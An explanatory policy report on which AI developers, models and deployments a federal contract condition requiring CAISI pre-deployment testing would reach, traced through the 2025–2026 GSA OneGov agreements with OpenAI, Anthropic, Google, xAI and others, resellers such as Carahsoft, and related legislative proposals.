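# Which AI developers and deployments a federal contract testing condition would reach: the 2025 GSA OneGov and Defense Department deals

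## What a testing condition is and how the federal government buys AI

A testing condition is a term in a government contract that makes a sale depend on the developer letting a government body test its AI model. In the simplest version, a company that wants to sell AI to federal agencies must let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, examine its frontier models before deploying them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in 2025 and 2026 included the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

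All four companies agreed in 2025 to supply these models to federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiated near-free access to their chatbots through its OneGov programme. The Defense Department gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million in June and gave the other three companies awards with the same limit in July. No federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing before release, so some advocates of testing want the government to use its position as a customer to require it.

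*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reviews the statutes a president might use to order model testing and finds that none fits well. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise the production of critical materials and gather information from industry. Joe Biden relied on it for a testing requirement in a 2023 order, which Donald Trump rescinded in 2025. In Ball and Frazier's reading, none of the act's powers comfortably covers making a company hand over a model.

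A buyer doesn't need such power, because it can choose what it buys and on what terms. According to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the government often uses its purchasing power this way, by making compliance a condition of award.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change matches an executive order, reported by ExecutiveGov, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The proposals of spring and summer 2026 use the name CAISI.

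The office's work has stayed much the same. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This role gives it no authority to pass or fail a model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that, as of June 2026, the office also lacked formal authorization from Congress. The leading developers give it early access to their models by agreement, without a sales contract.

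### The proposals and their triggers

The fullest proposal to tie contracts to this kind of testing is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, sent to Trump on 11 May. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House was considering some form of review. To enforce a review, Carson suggested that NIST and CAISI write the evaluation methods, that developers report to the government under the Defense Production Act, and that agencies start "conditioning federal contracts on having completed the established pre-deployment evaluation" and on "receiving a greenlight for release".

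Requiring a greenlight makes this condition much stronger than a demand for access. A developer satisfies an access condition by opening its model to the testers, whatever they find. Under Carson's version, it must also get approval, so somebody must set a pass mark. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reported for Reuters that companies that fail would lose their eligibility.

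The letter does not specify who would give the greenlight. It gives CAISI "at a minimum" a technical advisory role and mentions a possible working group and the national laboratories. It also does not specify whether the condition would apply to all federal contracts or only to those for AI.

Carson would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. He proposed to cover developers with "$100 million or more in aggregate compute expenditure on frontier model training" in the preceding twelve months, as well as frontier developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI products and services. Affiliates would count together, so that a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up. He reasoned that a system's abilities now come partly from the software around the model and the computing power behind it, so a threshold that describes the model alone would soon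 be out of date.

That trigger fits the contract penalty poorly, because the thresholds select companies by size, whether or not they sell to the government, while losing contracts hurts only those that do. A large developer with no federal customers would fall under the review but could ignore it without losing any contracts. The letter's other measures would have to cover that case. Carson asked for a reporting duty in the short run and, once Congress could create it, an enforcement office in the Commerce Department with civil penalties. He would use the Defense Production Act to require the reporting, which is the kind of use that Ball and Frazier doubt.

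By August the same group had moved to legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes duties set by statute, with no contract condition. A covered developer must have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic performed in training) and must also have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Under the May letter, meeting either of its two tests was enough. The August document also counts a developer's internal use of its own model as deployment, and an agency's purchase would not normally affect such use.

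Other proposals start from the purchase or from the government's use of a model:

- Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025) urged the White House budget office to keep and improve testing "as part of the government procurement process". The trigger is the purchase. The group wanted tests for false outputs, obedience to human commands, resistance to attack, dangerous capabilities and privacy, a list much closer to what an ordinary buyer worries about than CAISI's is.
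- According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House cyber office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models "before they're deployed by federal, state and local governments". Here the trigger is a government deployment. A model could have been on public sale for a year before anyone tested it under this rule.
- Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand combined contract and company in S. 5601, introduced on 29 September 2026. As described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, if they spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. It requires security reports and incident notices, and no testing. Its definition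 is still useful, because the last part catches a contractor that builds on somebody else's model.

Unlike a condition on federal purchases, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would apply even to developers that have never sold the government anything. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would require developers of "covered foundation models" to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first release and again after substantial modifications.

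A testing condition could also take effect without being called one. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing can compel participation anyway. Congress could write the requirement into procurement law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The White House could put it into purchasing rules. A single agency could make participation an eligibility requirement in its request for bids, or give participating bidders a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score may have more effect at first, because companies adjust to it before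 anyone has announced a mandate.

She does not recommend this. She worries that the June order gives the decisive judgement to the director of the NSA, who would work from a classified benchmark, so a company could lose federal business over a standard it cannot see or easily challenge.

### Reach

The reach of a testing condition is the set of developers, models and deployments to which it would apply. A condition can reach a developer without reaching all of its models or deployments. Suppose a developer sells an agency a chat service that runs on last year's model, offers a newer model to the public and uses a third, unreleased model for its own research. A condition on "the model supplied" would reach only the first, while a condition on "all the contractor's frontier models" might reach all three, provided that the developer is the contractor.

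A testing condition's reach also depends on its timing. "Before deployment" can mean before the developer's staff use the model, before its public release, or before an agency starts using it, and these dates may be months apart. Only the first two would let the government examine a model before the public has it.

### How agencies buy AI

Whether the developer is the contractor depends on how the agency buys. A common route for commercial software is the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing list of pre-approved suppliers and prices. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT products to the list (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). A sale happens only when an agency places an order with a supplier for a stated quantity at a stated price, such as 3,000 chatbot accounts for a year. A testing condition in the schedule contract would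 bind the supplier before any agency had bought anything, while the same condition in an order would cover only that purchase.

The supplier on the schedule may be a reseller, a company that sells another company's product through its own government contract. For example, a software distributor can sell agencies licences for a chatbot it did not help build.

Large agreements often have a ceiling, the most the government may spend under them. The Defense Department's 2025 awards, for example, were for "up to $200 million" each, but the department could spend a small fraction of that. For work like this, the department often uses an other transaction agreement, typically for a prototype, which is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. It might pay a developer to build a trial logistics assistant on terms the two sides write themselves. A testing clause added to the Federal Acquisition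 Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary contracts, would not automatically appear in such an agreement, so officials would have to negotiate it in.

Flowdown is a contractor's duty to pass contract terms on to its subcontractors and suppliers. Tillipman notes that contractors must pass a 2026 Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI" to subcontractors at every tier. Even where no clause requires flowdown, a contractor that certifies its compliance can face a fraud claim if a supplier's failure makes the certification false, so it has good reason to write the same duties into its supply agreements. A model provider can therefore end up with federal obligations without signing anything with the government.

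Adding a testing condition to an existing chatbot subscription would normally require the seller's agreement. In a contract for custom work, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, can usually order changes within the contract's general scope and adjust the price afterwards. But a chatbot subscription is normally a commercial product, and the standard commercial clause allows changes to the terms only by written agreement of both sides. The seller might well agree, since the government can stop ordering, decline to renew or end the contract for its own convenience. Adding a testing condition to a new contract is simpler. GSA's own clause for language models has been in force since October 2026, and a testing duty could take the same form.

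### One purchase, four questions

The company that signs a federal order can be far removed from the company that developed the AI model. In a hypothetical case, a federal museum agency wants software to summarise letters from the public. It signs a one-year, $400,000 order with Brackwater Supply, a reseller on the schedule. The software comes from a small firm called Quillmark, which sends each letter to a model that Hollin Labs developed and runs on its own servers. Hollin, the only company in the chain with a frontier model, may not know that the agency is using it.

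If the contract also required "the contractor" to give CAISI access to its frontier models before deployment, Brackwater would already comply because it has no frontier models. If the requirement instead covered any model used to perform the contract, Brackwater would need Hollin's consent, probably through Quillmark. Hollin could refuse, but it would lose its share of $400,000.

Four questions bring out these facts for any real agreement:

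1. Who signed? In the museum purchase, a reseller did, so a duty on the signer misses the developer unless it flows down.
2. Which models does the agreement supply? Hollin's current model, and perhaps its successor if Quillmark switches during the year, but nothing that Hollin keeps back.
3. Which deployments does it cover? One letter-summarising tool in one agency. Hollin's consumer app, its sales to other businesses and its internal research all lie outside the order.
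4. How long does it last, and what is it worth? One year and $400,000, which sets a rough limit on what Hollin would give up to keep the sale. With a near-free agreement the sum at risk is close to nothing, and a developer's willingness to accept testing would have to come from whatever else it hopes to gain by having the government as a customer.

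## The GSA agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

On 5 August 2025 GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies could now buy these tools on terms GSA had already negotiated, where negotiating their own would ordinarily take months, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA announced no requirement that the developers let CAISI test the models, but Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, said GSA was looking for truthfulness, accuracy and "freedom from ideological bias".

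GSA listed products, and a product's developer need not hold the contract under which agencies buy it. In *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*, Anthropic announced that agencies could do so on "pre-negotiated pricing and terms". Anthropic's cheapest offer came a week later, under a contract held by another company.

### The $1 offers

The day after the listing, GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its chat service for large organisations, to any participating federal agency for one year at $1. OpenAI would also provide unlimited use of its advanced models for "an additional 60 day period" and would offer introductory training and a user community for federal staff. Agencies would order through the schedule.

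The answers to the four questions from the museum example are mostly narrow here. GSA negotiated the offer with OpenAI but did not name the company whose schedule contract agencies would order through. It later explained on the programme's portal, *OneGov IT*, that many of the early offers ran through resellers. By November 2026, GSA's list of AI products, *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), was also directing ChatGPT buyers to a reseller. A duty on "the contractor" could easily have fallen on a reseller rather than on OpenAI.

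GSA's agreement with OpenAI ran for a year at a price too low to matter to the company. It gave agency staff a chat service, ChatGPT Enterprise, with whichever models OpenAI chose to include. OpenAI's strongest models were available on generous terms for sixty days, though GSA's wording leaves it unclear whether those days fell within the year or came after it. The offer did not cover consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI's sales to businesses or the models its researchers used in-house, and GSA did not mention Congress or the courts.

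GSA announced that price as $1 per agency, but in May 2026 its own portal listed $1 per user, and several news reports also gave the per-user figure for Anthropic's offer. The difference hardly affects the government's leverage. Even at $1 for each of the 3.5 million employees whom GSA later counted as having access to AI tools, the government would have paid all the suppliers together $3.5 million.

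Anthropic matched OpenAI's price six days later and made its offer to all three branches of government. GSA announced on 12 August that agencies could have Claude for Enterprise, the service Anthropic sells to companies, and Claude for Government for $1. Claude for Government supports sensitive but unclassified work at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the programme through which the government checks the security of cloud services. Within the executive branch, the offer covered civilian agencies but not the Defense Department. Congress and the judiciary could take it up once they had approved it. An agency would get "up to a full year" of use and some technical help from Anthropic.

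GSA told executive agencies to order through the schedule and told congressional and judicial agencies to use their own contracts, on the same terms. A testing condition in the schedule would therefore have covered a purchase of Claude by the Agriculture Department, for example, but not one by a Senate committee.

Agencies could also use Claude inside systems they already had, through Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and the data-analysis contractor Palantir, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025). In those cases, the company contracting with the government might be any of the three.

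### Carahsoft's contract

Executive agencies ordered Claude at the $1 price from a reseller, Carahsoft Technology Corporation, rather than from Anthropic. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* advertised the deal as available "exclusively" on Carahsoft's own GSA schedule. Carahsoft also listed legislative and judicial agencies as eligible buyers, which is hard to reconcile with GSA's instruction that those agencies use their own contracts. The two accounts agree that executive agencies ordered through the schedule contract, which Carahsoft held.

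GSA agreed on the offer with Anthropic, but Carahsoft held the contract under which agencies placed their orders. Carahsoft had the same role as the invented Brackwater Supply in the museum example, so a testing duty on "the contractor" would not have applied to Anthropic.

OneGov is meant to let GSA deal with manufacturers directly, and on its portal GSA called the use of resellers "an intentional transition period" that would end as it signed more direct contracts. GSA says that it will hold manufacturers to its security and supply-chain standards as a condition of taking part in OneGov, even where resellers make the delivery. In the meantime, it could also ask for testing as a condition when it negotiates a discount with a developer. It would then matter much less whether an order was placed under the developer's contract or a reseller's.

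Opponents of a testing condition could cite GSA's own drafting policy. The agency says it wants to adopt commercial terms wherever possible and to limit "government-unique requirements to those that are truly essential". Companies don't normally ask their software suppliers to submit products to a federal laboratory, so a testing duty is a government-unique requirement. Its supporters would have to show that an agency needs the test in order to buy a chatbot sensibly. That is easy to argue for tests of reliability and data security, but harder for CAISI's main subjects, such as whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, because that danger comes almost entirely from the model's other users.

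According to the portal, an agency may also authorise a contractor, in writing, to order from a OneGov agreement when this supports government work. A consulting firm could then use discounted ChatGPT in its own offices. A testing condition on the product would still cover that deployment, but one limited to "use by a federal agency" might not.

### Models that change after the sale

GSA and Anthropic both promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". This is an ordinary promise for a chat subscription, where the customer buys access to a service and the developer decides which model answers the questions. But a test tied to the date of purchase would not cover models added later.

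Suppose an agency orders a chat service in September under a contract that requires a CAISI test first. CAISI tests the model then on offer, and the agency signs. In January the developer puts a stronger model behind the same chat window. The agency hasn't bought anything new, so the contract doesn't require another test. By the following August, its staff may be using a model two generations newer than the one CAISI tested, which was the weakest they used all year.

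One way to close the gap is to freeze the model, so that the agency keeps the tested version until it next buys. The agency would then give up what GSA advertised. Freezing also suits some purchases better than others. A customer who builds software on a developer's API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) normally names the version it wants and can stay on it until the developer retires it. Chat users have much less control over which version they get.

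Another fix is to require a test before each new model reaches the agency. Developers make small adjustments all the time, so someone would have to decide when a revised model counts as new. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill sets the threshold at "substantial modifications", which leaves much open to interpretation. Some Claude models, but not all, are authorised for the Defense Department's more sensitive unclassified work on Amazon's government cloud, which is a rough precedent for admitting models one at a time. Those approvals cover the security of the hosting and don't assess whether the model is good at writing malware, but they show that government customers will tolerate getting some models later than others.

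Under that second repair, the developer also controls the timing. It could release a new model to the public in March, let CAISI test it in April and supply it to agencies in May. That would satisfy the contract, but the public would have had an untested model for a month. The promise of continuous updates would work against this, because a developer that must supply agencies as soon as it releases a model has to finish testing before release. The developer would probably ask GSA to relax that promise, though, and would have good reason to, since it charges agencies only $1 each.

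A duty on the company avoids the problem. If the supplier had to give CAISI pre-release access to every frontier model it develops during the agreement, it would not matter when the agency made its purchase or which models it received. Which models the agency receives is important for Anthropic's offer.

*GSA OneGov Initiative*, the purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, repeated the promise of frontier models but limited the $1 price to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". Haiku and Sonnet are Anthropic's smaller lines of models. The limit excluded the larger Opus line and Mythos, the model that prompted Carson's letter in May 2026. Carahsoft did not define "base models", but the meaning seems clear. A testing condition on "the models supplied" would have applied to each new Sonnet model, which some definitions of a frontier model would include, but not to Mythos, which set off the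 argument about testing.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described a federal security team that used Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a critical system in about two days, after human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. Given Carahsoft's limit, the team presumably got Mythos under another arrangement, which a condition on the OneGov offer would not have covered.

### When the $1 offers ended

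Published end dates for Anthropic's offer differ because the date changed twice. Carahsoft's first guide gave 10 August 2026, two days short of a year after GSA's announcement. A reissue of Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, in circulation by July, gave 30 September and left the other terms unchanged. On 17 September, FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reported a new end date of 31 October, based on an update to a website. FedScoop described 30 September as the original date, but it was the second. During the same year, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in May GSA's portal listed no Claude offer.

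The end date of OpenAI's offer changed once. GSA's portal gave it as 13 August 2026. That day Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told an industry forum that some manufacturers had "already agreed to extend" their offers. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reported her remarks and listed the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude deals as expiring in September. MeriTalk later gave the ChatGPT date as 30 September, the last day of the federal financial year.

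For Claude, both the offer and the access expired on the stated date, no matter when an agency had ordered. An agency that signed up in May 2026 under the first guide therefore got about three months of use. Because every agency's access ended on the same date, new terms could apply to all of them at once. If each agency had instead received a full year from its own order, a testing condition introduced in August 2026 could have left some agencies on subscriptions without it until the following summer.

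### Discounts on metered use

GSA replaced both offers with agreements under which agencies pay for the tokens they use. A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, that developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes. GSA announced OpenAI's terms on 10 September 2026 and Anthropic's on 27 October.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on metered use | 50% | 40% |
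| Products | ChatGPT models, including GPT-6 Astra; cyber-defence tools for verified buyers | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API |
| Minimum order | None | None |
| Buyers | Federal (all three branches), state, local and tribal governments | The same, plus territorial governments |
| Ways to buy | From OpenAI, through resellers, on cloud marketplaces | From Anthropic, through resellers; on cloud services in the following months |
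| End | 31 December 2028 | January 2029 |

OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 October and runs for 27 months. The company waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. GSA's announcement of the Anthropic deal gave no expiry date, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The January 2029 date comes from the 25 November version of the *Buy SI* list.

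Under these terms, who signs the contract depends on how the agency orders. An agency can buy directly from Anthropic, but one that follows GSA's list will contact a reseller. An agency might also buy Claude through Google's Vertex AI service, under a contract that Google holds. If that contract required "the contractor" to submit its frontier models to CAISI, Google would have to submit Gemini but not Claude, the model the agency uses. A developer could easily avoid a condition that binds only the signer by steering its government customers to a reseller. A condition that names the model's developer, whoever sells the model, can't be avoided this way.

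The new agreements cover more of the models and products that CAISI exists to examine. OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, and offered verified government buyers half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its cyber-defence product. Anthropic's 40% discount applies to all the Claude models it offers to government customers (ExecutiveGov, 2026), and the earlier restriction to Haiku and Sonnet appears to be gone. A condition on "the models supplied" would therefore reach much further than it would have in 2025. But it would still apply only to the models a developer chooses to offer the government, so a developer could keep a model out of testing by leaving it out of the catalogue.

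In 2025 agencies were buying finished chat services. With API access, an agency or its contractor can build Claude into its own software, such as a tool that sorts benefit claims or one that rewrites old code. Each tool is a separate deployment, and Anthropic may know little about it. CAISI could test the underlying model once for all of them, but that test would not show how the claims tool behaves, which is the sort of thing the Center for AI Policy wanted agencies to check.

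Whether the condition covers state and local purchases depends on where it is written. If it is part of the terms GSA negotiates for OneGov, a developer has to accept it to keep any of its OneGov sales, including those to states and cities. If it appears only in a federal agency's order, a state such as Utah can buy the same model without it. Anthropic reported that Utah gave Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to 34 developers in ten agencies.

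### What the savings figures measure

GSA presents OneGov chiefly as a way to save money. In July 2026, MeriTalk's *GSA Inks OneGov Deal With CORAS for Agentic AI Capabilities* put the programme's savings at $1.1 billion in its first year, with an estimated $1.5 billion by the end of the year. By 10 September GSA claimed $1.68 billion, about $1.4 billion of it from AI agreements. By 27 October the total was more than $1.8 billion, including about $1.6 billion from AI.

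These are GSA's own figures, and its announcements include neither a method nor an audit. A discount saves money only relative to what the buyer would otherwise have paid. GSA may have multiplied the number of employees with access by a commercial subscription price. That would produce a very large saving from a $1 deal, mostly from subscriptions that agencies might never have bought at full price. This is a guess, but the September figures work out at $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, which is hard to reach any other way when the price was close to zero.

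GSA's user figures count employees to whom an agreement has made AI tools available, so they don't show how many use the tools in a given week. In May 2026 Smeltzer reported more than 120 orders covering about 3.4 million people, or roughly 28,000 per order, so agencies were evidently signing up whole workforces. OpenAI's figure of over a million is ambiguous in the same way. In one FedScoop report, an OpenAI spokesperson describes them as "users" across federal, state and local government, and in another the company says that over a million government employees "have access". OpenAI's figure of 23 million is the entire public-sector workforce that the 2026 agreement could reach.

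Anthropic reported that about 500 government organisations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February 2026, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. It did not give the starting numbers. February is also an awkward baseline because Trump told agencies that month to stop using the company's products. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) pointed out that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures.

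Anthropic forecasts that its new discount will save governments $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the 40% discount, governments would use $2.5 billion of Claude at list prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for it. Unlike GSA's savings totals, this gives an estimate of what Anthropic would stand to lose, though it is the company's own guess and nobody has committed to the purchases. On the old terms, 120 orders at $1 each would have brought in $120 for all the AI suppliers combined.

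### Adding a condition at renewal

When a contract expires, the main legal obstacle to a testing condition goes away, which is the seller's right to refuse new terms in the middle of a commercial subscription. The developer has no old terms to fall back on, and the two sides are negotiating anyway. In 2026 GSA used this opportunity to include its own AI terms and conditions in OpenAI's new agreement. Those terms were drafted to protect government data, and neither GSA's announcement nor Anthropic's October post mentions a duty to let the government test a model before release. Carson had asked Trump for such a duty in a letter in May, when both $1 offers were due to expire that summer.

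Bargaining power at renewal is less one-sided than that might suggest. Laura Stanton, who was running GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had launched the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase. But a trial also creates habits, and FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) warned that "behavioral dependency" might lock in federal workers, millions of whom had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers know that an official who threatens to let a subscription lapse over a testing dispute must be willing to take a working tool away from tens of thousands of colleagues. The threat is more believable when agencies can move to another supplier, and GSA's list still offered several.

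Under the $1 offers, a developer that rejected testing would have lost little besides its government users and the prospect of selling to them later. Under metered prices, a developer that refuses loses revenue every month, and the loss grows as agencies use more. Delay also reduces revenue, because a developer can't charge agencies for a new model that is waiting for CAISI to test it. This gives the developer a reason to submit the model early, which should shorten the gap between public release and supply to agencies.

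A developer charging a real price can also bargain over testing. It could accept testing but offer a 30% discount instead of 40%, so the government would pay for the tests through its software bill. GSA would have to decide whether the tests were worth the smaller discount, and its savings totals would make the decision look worse than it was.

The agreements contain no minimum order, so the amount of money at stake remains uncertain. An agency can stop buying at any time, and some will ration use. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cited the research firms Gartner and Forrester on how hard metered costs are to predict. Forrester's Tracy Woo warned that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill. A finance office may respond to such a bill by capping use, and a developer that expects caps will value the government's business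 less when asked to open its models to testers.

The next chance of this kind will come when both agreements expire, within weeks of the end of Trump's term in January 2029, so an outgoing or very new administration will negotiate their successors. Until then, GSA would need the developers' consent to add a testing condition, or it would have to work through the schedule contracts themselves. Smeltzer said in August that agencies had used the $1 deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, and a condition written only into OneGov would not change those contracts.

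## Google, xAI and the other AI suppliers in OneGov

In late November 2026 Google was still selling Gemini to federal agencies at its 2025 price, although OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to metered charges. GSA announced the agreement, called Gemini for Government, on 21 August 2025 at $0.47 per agency. It gave agencies the Gemini models, a search tool, image and video generation, the research assistant NotebookLM and several ready-made agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agency staff could also build their own agents. Google's cloud products held FedRAMP High authorisation, the same security level as Claude for Government.

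The published end date of Google's offer moved three times. GSA first announced that the offer was valid through 2026, and its May listing, *OneGov Agreements* (2026), gave 31 December. By late August GSA had changed the date on its portal to 30 September. Google then extended the offer to 15 November, according to FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Two days after that date, GSA's website showed a new one of 28 February 2027, as FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported. In autumn 2026, Google therefore extended its existing agreement at the same price rather than negotiating a successor, as OpenAI and Anthropic had.

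Agencies order Gemini for Government through Carahsoft, the reseller that also held the contract for Claude's $1 offer. Khalsa (2026) writes in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, an article for Carahsoft, that an agency must take at least 1,000 licences and can then add users free. She says the price lasts "one full year", and the February 2027 date appears to be the last day to order. If so, an agency that orders that month could stay on the old terms until February 2028, even if GSA and Google agree new ones in the meantime. Anthropic's offer ended on the same date for every agency, so ordering late couldn't extend the terms.

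Agencies can also get Gemini through another Google agreement, for Google Workspace. Gemini is built into this suite of email, documents and video calls, which agencies can buy at roughly a third of the usual price until the end of 2026. Khalsa gives the discounted prices as $257.40 per user per year for the fuller version and $176.64 for staff who don't work at a desk. She also reports that the Transportation Department chose Workspace for more than 70,000 employees, which would cost between $12 million and $18 million a year at those prices. A testing condition written only into Gemini for Government would put 47 cents of Google's revenue from the department at risk, and the department could keep using Gemini in Workspace.

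### xAI, Meta and the rest

GSA (2025) announced xAI's agreement on 25 September 2025 and confirmed the reported price of $0.42 per organisation. The offer lasts 18 months, to March 2027, and xAI promised engineers to help agencies set up the tools. GSA also described an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions in line with FedRAMP and Defense Department security levels, which suggests that the 42-cent version did not initially meet them.

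GSA's announcement named the models as Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. In August 2026 its portal listed Grok 4 and Grok 4 Mini, and still called them xAI's "latest reasoning models". This list may limit what xAI supplies or only describe it. If the xAI agreement covers only the models it names, without the continuous updates that Anthropic promised, a condition on "the models supplied" would not reach a newer Grok.

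GSA tested Grok 4 before signing. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* quoted an agency official who said GSA's AI safety team had found the model within its guidelines. So a buyer can test a frontier model before purchase, at least when it wants to. But xAI had already released Grok 4 to the public in July, so the test came before only the government's deployment. GSA also applied its own guidelines, and meeting them may not be much evidence about the weapons and hacking risks that CAISI examines.

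Meta's place in OneGov is less clear. PYMNTS's *xAI Offers Federal Agencies Grok AI Models and Support for 42 Cents* dated Meta's partnership with the government to 22 September 2025. SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI* gave the price as zero, and ExecutiveGov's *How GSA’s OneGov Is Attempting to Simplify Federal Tech Procurement* counted Meta among the OneGov companies. But GSA's portal had no entry for Meta in August 2026, and neither did its list of AI products in November. The most likely reason is that agencies have nothing to order, since Meta publishes the trained parameters of its Llama models for anyone to download.

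The other agreements that bring frontier models to agencies are with companies that have broader businesses or with firms that use other developers' models. GSA signed an agreement with Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, on 19 November 2025 (GSA, 2025). The agreement's stated 18-month term would end in May 2027, but the portal gives an end date of 31 March. Microsoft and Amazon had signed by December 2025, when GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) counted 19 agreements.

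| Supplier | What agencies get | Price | Announced | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 | 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 | 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity | Search and drafting with several developers' models | $0.25 per agency | November 2025 | 31 March 2027 |
| Meta | Llama models, to download | Free | September 2025 | None listed |
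| Microsoft | Copilot assistant, Azure cloud, office software | Copilot free for a year; 20% off Azure | 2025 | Varies by product |
| Amazon | Cloud services | Up to $1 billion in credits, shared among agencies | 2025 | 31 December 2028 |
| CORAS | Agents for reports and analysis | 40% or 80% off | July 2026 | 30 September 2027 |
| (US)AI | Platform for building AI tools | Up to 30% off | October 2026 | 30 September 2028 |

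The Google, xAI and Perplexity offers all end within five weeks of one another in early 2027. If GSA wanted to add a testing condition by agreement, it could raise it with all three companies at once. It may not get another chance soon, because its December 2025 guidance asked suppliers for offers that last until at least 30 September 2027, and ideally for the rest of the administration. New agreements signed in March 2027 without a testing condition could run to January 2029.

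### Three kinds of supplier

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell their own models, so when one of them signs a contract, it can give CAISI access to the model before release without anyone else's agreement. This is true even when the sale goes through a reseller, as it does for most of these offers.

Cloud companies rent out computing power and access to several developers' models. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer Claude, and Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and others on Azure. The cloud company runs the model on its own machines and bills the customer, but it doesn't decide when the developer finishes a new version or who sees it first.

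Cloud agreements are also hard to recognise as AI purchases. Amazon's OneGov credits can pay for moving old databases to its cloud. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports that the first agency to use the deal was the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, where the contractor GDIT moved the agency's work onto Amazon's servers at the OneGov rate. Suppose the agency's programmers later start sending requests to Claude through Bedrock. The agency would not have bought an AI product, so a condition that GSA put only in contracts for AI products would not apply, even though the agency would be using a frontier model.

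Many software firms build on a model they did not make, and CORAS, judging from its announcement, appears to be one of them. GSA describes its main product, GARY, as an "agentic AI orchestrator" that directs specialised agents to turn a plain request into a finished report, with a person approving the results. GSA did not name the model that writes the reports. An official applying a testing condition would first have to identify it, and CORAS might switch models before the contract ends in September 2027.

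The October 2026 agreement with (US)AI, a small company in Maryland, covers a platform that lets agencies build and run their own AI tools with "approved AI models of their choice", according to MeriTalk. An agency may not have picked a model when it signs, so there may be nothing for CAISI to test at that point. It would be better to attach the testing condition to the approval of models. An agency could decline to approve any model that CAISI hasn't examined, without changing its contract with (US)AI.

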